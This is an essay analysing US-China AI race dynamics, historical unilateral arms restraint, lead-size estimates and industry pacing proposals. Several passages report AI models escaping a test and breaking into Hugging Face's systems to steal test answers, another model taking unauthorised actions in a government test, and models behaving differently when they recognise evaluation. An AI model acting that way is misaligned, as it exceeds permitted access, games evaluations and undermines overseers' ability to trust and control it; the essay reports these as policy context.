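If both countries stopped training more capable models tomorrow, China would be agreeing to remain second, although it has closed much of the gap before. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models went from about 15% behind American ones on benchmark scores early in 2026 to about 3% behind in October. The gap has since grown, but a government that expects to catch up again will not want to agree now to stay behind.

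An equal ceiling has the opposite problem. If the United States is six months ahead and stops at a level that China is also allowed to reach, it could lose its lead in about six months. A ceiling far above both countries' current levels would avoid that for now, but it wouldn't restrain either country until that country came close to it.

Disagreement about who is winning makes a compromise harder still. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 how two states can fail to reach a deal that would spare both a damaging war, because each is too optimistic about winning. The same reasoning applies to a race. Suppose leading in AI is worth 100 points, which an agreement would divide, and the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race while China thinks it has a 50% chance. If the danger and expense of racing take *c* points from each country, the United States will demand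 at least 80 − *c* and China at least 50 − *c*. Their demands add up to 130 − 2*c*, so no division can satisfy both unless *c* is at least 15.

If both governments gave the United States an 80 percent chance of winning and China 20 percent, their demands would add up to 100 − 2*c*, so any cost of racing would leave room for a deal. China would get a small share of the benefits, but it would not expect to do better by racing.

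The two countries seem to disagree about who is ahead. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are years behind, while Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side can find a measure that supports its view, since China is much closer to the United States on some model benchmarks than in chips. These are public statements, and officials may be less confident in private. Better shared information about capability could make an agreement easier, though in some of the race models it can also make close rivals take more risks.

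Even if the United States and China agreed about the odds, they would still have to trust each other. China would have to believe that the United States would not end the deal while ahead, and the United States would have to believe that China would not end it after catching up.

### What the two could trade

The United States could offer China concessions for accepting second place, much as Britain and the United States did for Japan when it accepted a smaller navy. Or it could give up its lead in return for inspections that would make a secret Chinese project difficult. The table lists some possible American offers, with objections that each government might raise.

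| American offer | Possible Chinese objection | Possible American objection |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced chips | Washington could stop deliveries later | China could use the chips to break the limit |
| Rented computing power abroad | Washington could have it switched off | Chinese developers would advance faster |
| Use of leading American models to find software flaws | Americans might learn where Chinese systems are weak | Chinese hackers could use the same models |
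| The same ceiling for both countries | The United States would reach it first | The American lead would shrink |

Rented computing may be the easiest of these to trade for restraint. A chip that has arrived in China is hard to take back, but the owner of a data centre in, say, Malaysia can measure how much computing a Chinese customer uses and cut it off if the customer breaks the rules. China would want a guarantee that Washington could not have access cut off for unrelated reasons. The November measures restricted this kind of access before either government had tried to bargain with it.

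Access to American models would address the Chinese security minister's fear of foreign AI that finds software flaws. Anthropic has let about 150 organisations, including NATO, use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own systems, according to the Fudan scholars. Chinese banks or power companies seem unlikely to get the same access soon. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. More modestly, each government could warn the other about serious flaws that its companies discover.

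China could also offer reliable supplies of rare earths or access for inspectors. Access for inspectors would matter more for a limit on AI, but China would probably demand a lot in return. Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to hold talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be cautious.

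Thorbecke argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the talks must be kept separate from the economic contest, because existential risks should not become bargaining chips. This makes sense for the incident channel, since both countries benefit from it without needing compensation, and neither should be able to shut it down over a tariff dispute. But a limit on development would burden the two countries unequally, and if chips and trade are excluded from the talks, the United States has little to offer in compensation. The talks began within the trade negotiations, which makes it easier to exchange concessions but also exposes the channel to trade disputes, such as those over soya beans.

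### How far the steps go

| Step | Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Written by both governments | A limit on use |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Written by both governments | Communication |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Written by both governments | Communication, with "incident" undefined |
| AI under human control, November 2026 | Xi's appeal in the Chinese account | A general aim |
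| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | Undefined |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's remarks | A limit on use, if both sides accept it |

None of these steps limits how capable an AI system may become or how much computing power anyone may use to train one, so both governments could keep every promise in the table and still train larger models.

Many specialists did not expect more. Before the Washington summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to talk about. At a Brookings discussion in October, James Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. China Daily reports that he said the countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He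 thought shared standards and guidelines were more realistic.

Technical talks could supply some of that data. Sheehan suggested at the same event that experts compare ways of testing for loss of control, including tests for models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. The two countries could do this without slowing down or trusting each other much. Comparing tests might also bring their views of the danger closer, and a government that learned its own models could evade its tests would have more reason to want a limit.

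Chinese scholars can be hopeful about cooperation on AI while doubting that states will restrain its development. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary that called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The paper that said no state was inclined to limit its capabilities came from the same university less than a month later. The two views are compatible because the two countries can share warnings about accidents without giving up their positions in the race.

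By early December the two governments had held one known session of the dialogue, in September, and had agreed to set up the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced the exchange due in November, published a definition of an incident or said that the channel was working. Kyle Chan of Brookings had hoped that the November meeting would establish regular talks and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, and considered both feasible. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

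## When one side can hold back alone

A government can slow down first, without its rival's agreement, and see what the rival does. American and Soviet leaders tried this in 1958, 1963, 1969 and 1991. The results ranged from a treaty within eight weeks to a secret weapons programme that grew for years.

### Four times a leader went first

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda. That August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin. By early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped. The United States lost little by pausing at first, because it had carried out 77 tests that year and its laboratories had plenty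 of results to study.

The moratorium was not binding, however, and no inspectors verified it. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest in history, so it had clearly prepared during the moratorium. The United States conducted an underground test within about two weeks of the first Soviet one, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

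On 10 June 1963 Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise needed no inspectors, because instruments could detect such tests from far away. The United States gave up little, since it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests seven months earlier and could continue underground. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the Soviet Union stopped jamming the Voice of America, and eight weeks later the Partial Test Ban Treaty made the promise binding. The United States has kept it ever since. The speech may have been only part of the reason for the treaty, because Khrushchev had already agreed to host the talks.

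On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the American armed forces saw little use for. He promised to destroy the stockpile and limited research to defence. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that germ weapons are cheap, so an American programme would mainly teach poorer countries how to make them. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme anyway. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run it, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still running theirs in secret. The United States has kept to Nixon's decision for 57 years because the decision never depended on what the Soviet Union did.

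On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 warheads, and remove others from surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet-led alliance in Europe had dissolved that summer, so these weapons were no longer needed to stop an invading army. Bush also had reason to want a quick Soviet response, because after a failed coup in Moscow that August, American officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither country could verify the other's cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had promised to eliminate. Most of the cuts have lasted, though Russia announced in 2023 that it was moving short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus.

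### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood designed a policy of such moves in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It makes the concession on the promised date whatever the rival says, and invites a response without demanding one. The rival must be able to see that the concession has been made, and no concession may weaken the state's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. If the rival responds in kind, the next concession can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state resists that move and keeps the offer open.

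The grim trigger strategy can keep two states restrained if they already are, but it gives them no way to stop once they are racing. Osgood's scheme gives them one, because one side holds back before it has much reason to trust the other.

A concession works by changing what the rival believes, so it has to cost something. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this argument in 2000. Suppose China thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States sincerely wants mutual restraint. A sincere United States would take a certain step 90% of the time, and an insincere one 30% of the time. After seeing the step, China should raise its estimate to

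(0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%.

In the first trust dilemma above, a country should restrain if it is more than 50% sure of its rival, so this step would be enough. But if the step is so easy that an insincere United States would take it 80% of the time, China's estimate rises only to 43%. The Soviet offer of March 1958 had this problem, because the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by stopping tests just after a series had ended.

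An American president might announce that no company in the country would start an AI training run above a stated size for three months from 1 March. The president could invite foreign experts to read the data centres' power meters, and offer to extend the pause if China began its own.

### How well AI fits the pattern

In each of the four cases, a leader gave up something the country could do without. Frontier AI development is much harder to give up, since both governments think their economies and armed forces will depend on it. A government could start by giving up the kind of development it wants least. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people. A country that expects to lose control of that process would give up less by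 forgoing it. Similarly, the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses alone only if it fears catastrophe enough, and a larger lead reduces how much fear is needed.

Restraint is also safer if a state can reverse it quickly. A state can reverse an AI pause quickly because the chips and staff stay in place, and a company can restart a training run much faster than the United States restarted atmospheric tests. The country would still lose the time it spent paused. A pause that is easy to end is also less convincing to a rival, especially one that remembers how much the Soviet Union prepared before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961.

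Visibility is a bigger problem. Anyone with the right instruments could confirm that Kennedy was keeping his promise, but Soviet officials could not see inside American germ laboratories and did not believe Nixon. A pause in AI training is more like Nixon's case. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things that outsiders could track: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measurements would help China notice an American slowdown if it trusted the figures.

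The details that would prove a slowdown might also help a rival catch up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access to the company's internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. If the US government slowed down, it might have to rely on the same arrangement, and Beijing would have to trust an American evaluator's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

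### How large the American lead is

A country that holds back alone spends its lead, so it matters how much it has. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025, Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China and that this was worth one to two years. If every tenfold advantage is worth the same, a country with *R* times its rival's compute has a lead of

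12 to 24 months × log₁₀ *R*.

Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. Without chip smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If that ratio held for total compute, it would give the United States a lead of 18–36 months. Large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the ratio to about two and the corresponding lead to 4–7 months.

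By the same formula, safety rules that raise the cost of training by 2% would shorten the lead by three to six days. Alexander allows that his estimate could be far too low, but even a 10% increase would shorten the lead by only two to four weeks, which is far less than the effect of chip sales.

Comparisons of finished models suggest a shorter lead. According to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, Amodei judged in early 2025 that a DeepSeek model came close to American models that were 7–10 months older. Epoch AI estimated an average lead of seven months for 2023 to early 2026. In testimony for a House committee that April, Kyle Chan of Brookings put the gap at "several months or more". In the newest comparison, the index from early December, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, a wide gap that nobody has converted into months. Seven months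 is a reasonable guess for the present lead, though three months or a year would not be surprising.

Copying probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of estimate. Alexander writes that when one country makes an advance, the other usually learns of it or steals it quickly, so China can build better models than its own compute and research would allow. Published scores also leave out systems that companies keep private, and the gap between the best of those could be larger or smaller.

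### How many months a lead buys

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, measured at the normal speed of progress, and slows to a fraction *s* of that speed while the follower continues as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so the follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a seven-month lead, the leader can work at half speed for 14 months or stop for seven before the follower catches up. Either way, its development ends up seven months behind the original schedule, which gives it seven extra months for safety work.

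Now suppose that a share *k* of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's new results. That share slows down when the leader does, so the follower needs longer to draw level:

*L*/[(1 − *k*)(1 − *s*)] months.

In Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This corresponds to a *k* of one half.

| Lead | Time at half speed, no copying | Delay gained, no copying | Time at half speed, half copied | Delay gained, half copied |
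|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 18 months | 36 months | 18 months | 72 months | 36 months |

These figures assume that the leader is willing to spend its whole lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend only six months of its lead, or a quarter, on safety. A leader seven months ahead that spent the same share could run at half speed for three and a half months without copying, or for seven months with copying.

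*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The United States could gain even a year by holding back alone only if its lead were larger than it looks, or if China depended heavily on American results and the US government were willing to give up nearly all of its lead.

The follower's reliance on copying helps the leader hold back only while the follower has to wait for new results. If Chinese developers still have American research to absorb, they can keep up their speed for a while after the Americans slow down. Theft is worse, because a country that steals its rival's best model closes the gap at once. Alexander points out that California's SB 53, a safety law, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Rules like this could preserve more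 of the lead than they take away.

The calculation also assumes that both countries start at the same speed. If all American companies had sped up 1.9-fold, as METR estimates Anthropic has, and Chinese ones had not sped up at all, the Americans could slow down by 47% and still keep their current lead, though they would give up the chance to widen it. This is the most favourable case for holding back alone, but it depends on one company's results and on Chinese developers getting no similar help from AI. If Chinese developers sped up a lot while the United States was holding back, the lead could disappear much faster than in the table.

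### Whether the companies would slow down

Nixon could order the army to destroy its germ weapons, but an American president who wanted to slow AI would have to restrain private companies. The government can already stop a product quickly. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both measures limited deployment but did not require the companies to stop training.

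A limit on training would also worry investors, and many voters are investors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares.

The companies have been asking for limits since June, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster, and the average speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It could have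 paused alone immediately, but thought this would only change which company was in front.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development.

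The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone.

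Yet two companies soon paused some training for a short time without waiting for a treaty or a law. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

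The pauses are still weak evidence that companies would hold back for everyone's benefit. Each company was dealing with its own faulty systems and had customers and investors to reassure, so it may have gained more from stopping than it lost. A few weeks is also much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Under Osgood's rules, the companies would have announced the pauses in advance and asked rivals to match them, but Anthropic disclosed its pause afterwards, when no rival could match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

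In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

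Amodei published his plan that month. He feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
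2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of other companies. By November it had begun working with such evaluators. This is close to what Osgood recommended, since the company announced a small step, carried it out and invited others to follow. The first step also makes later steps easier to check.

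The second step may need a change in the law, or at least the government's protection, because American competition law can punish rivals that agree to restrict what they produce. So companies need the government's cooperation even if all of them want to slow down. Amodei does not ask for a halt to AI development, which he still calls infeasible and undesirable in his November essay, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

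### Limits the companies could share

In November, Pachocki proposed a way around some of these difficulties (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would individually adopt the same capability limits and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a call for agreed limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes building smarter AI as imperative, so it is not a call to stop.

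Pachocki's suggested measure, perplexity, has a simple definition. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually follow, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. Better models have lower perplexity. The expression inside the brackets is the model's loss, which companies already track during training.

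Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it to set a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

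The last of these seems the most serious. According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments for the summer's break-ins, so a limit on loss could push development towards the kind of training that had just gone wrong. Such a limit resembles the naval treaty that limited battleships but left navies free to compete in cruisers. However, Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, which could partly address this problem.

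The exchange was still useful. OpenAI had published a record of its models' loss going back to GPT-3.5, which companies rarely share, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Two fierce competitors had each disclosed a small secret without a contract. But neither slowed down, and a company that publishes its loss curve may be no more sincere about slowing down than one that doesn't.

### Whether pacing protects incumbents

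Critics suspect that the companies want limits because they are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in these proposals "functions like a moat". Amodei gives the critics some support by writing that coordinated pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

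Whether pacing protects the leader depends on the kind of limit. If every company has to move at half speed, a follower that was six months behind becomes 12 months behind, because it needs twice as long to cover the same ground. Under a ceiling, the leader has to wait while the others catch up, like the leader that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that wanted to protect its lead would therefore prefer a common speed limit to a ceiling, and it would be reasonable to ask Anthropic and OpenAI which they would accept.

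Fixed costs can protect large companies too. Alexander guesses that testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, or at most 0.1% of the $25–75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. The same tests would add 25% to the cost of a $100 million training run. The state laws he discusses avoid most of this problem by applying only to the biggest companies.

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and his main objection is to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei partly meets that objection in his November essay by asking for legislation with compulsory audits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports strict limits, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes acts against its short-term interests, but he considers its safety standards "woefully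 inadequate". He thinks the company does more to speed up the race by trying to stay in front than to make it safer by setting an example.

The charge applies least to a leading company or country that slows down alone, because its rivals then have a chance to overtake it. Beijing has reason to suspect that a pacing agreement would preserve the American lead, but it would have little reason to suspect this of an unconditional American slowdown. It might respond by slowing down too, or it might use the time to catch up.
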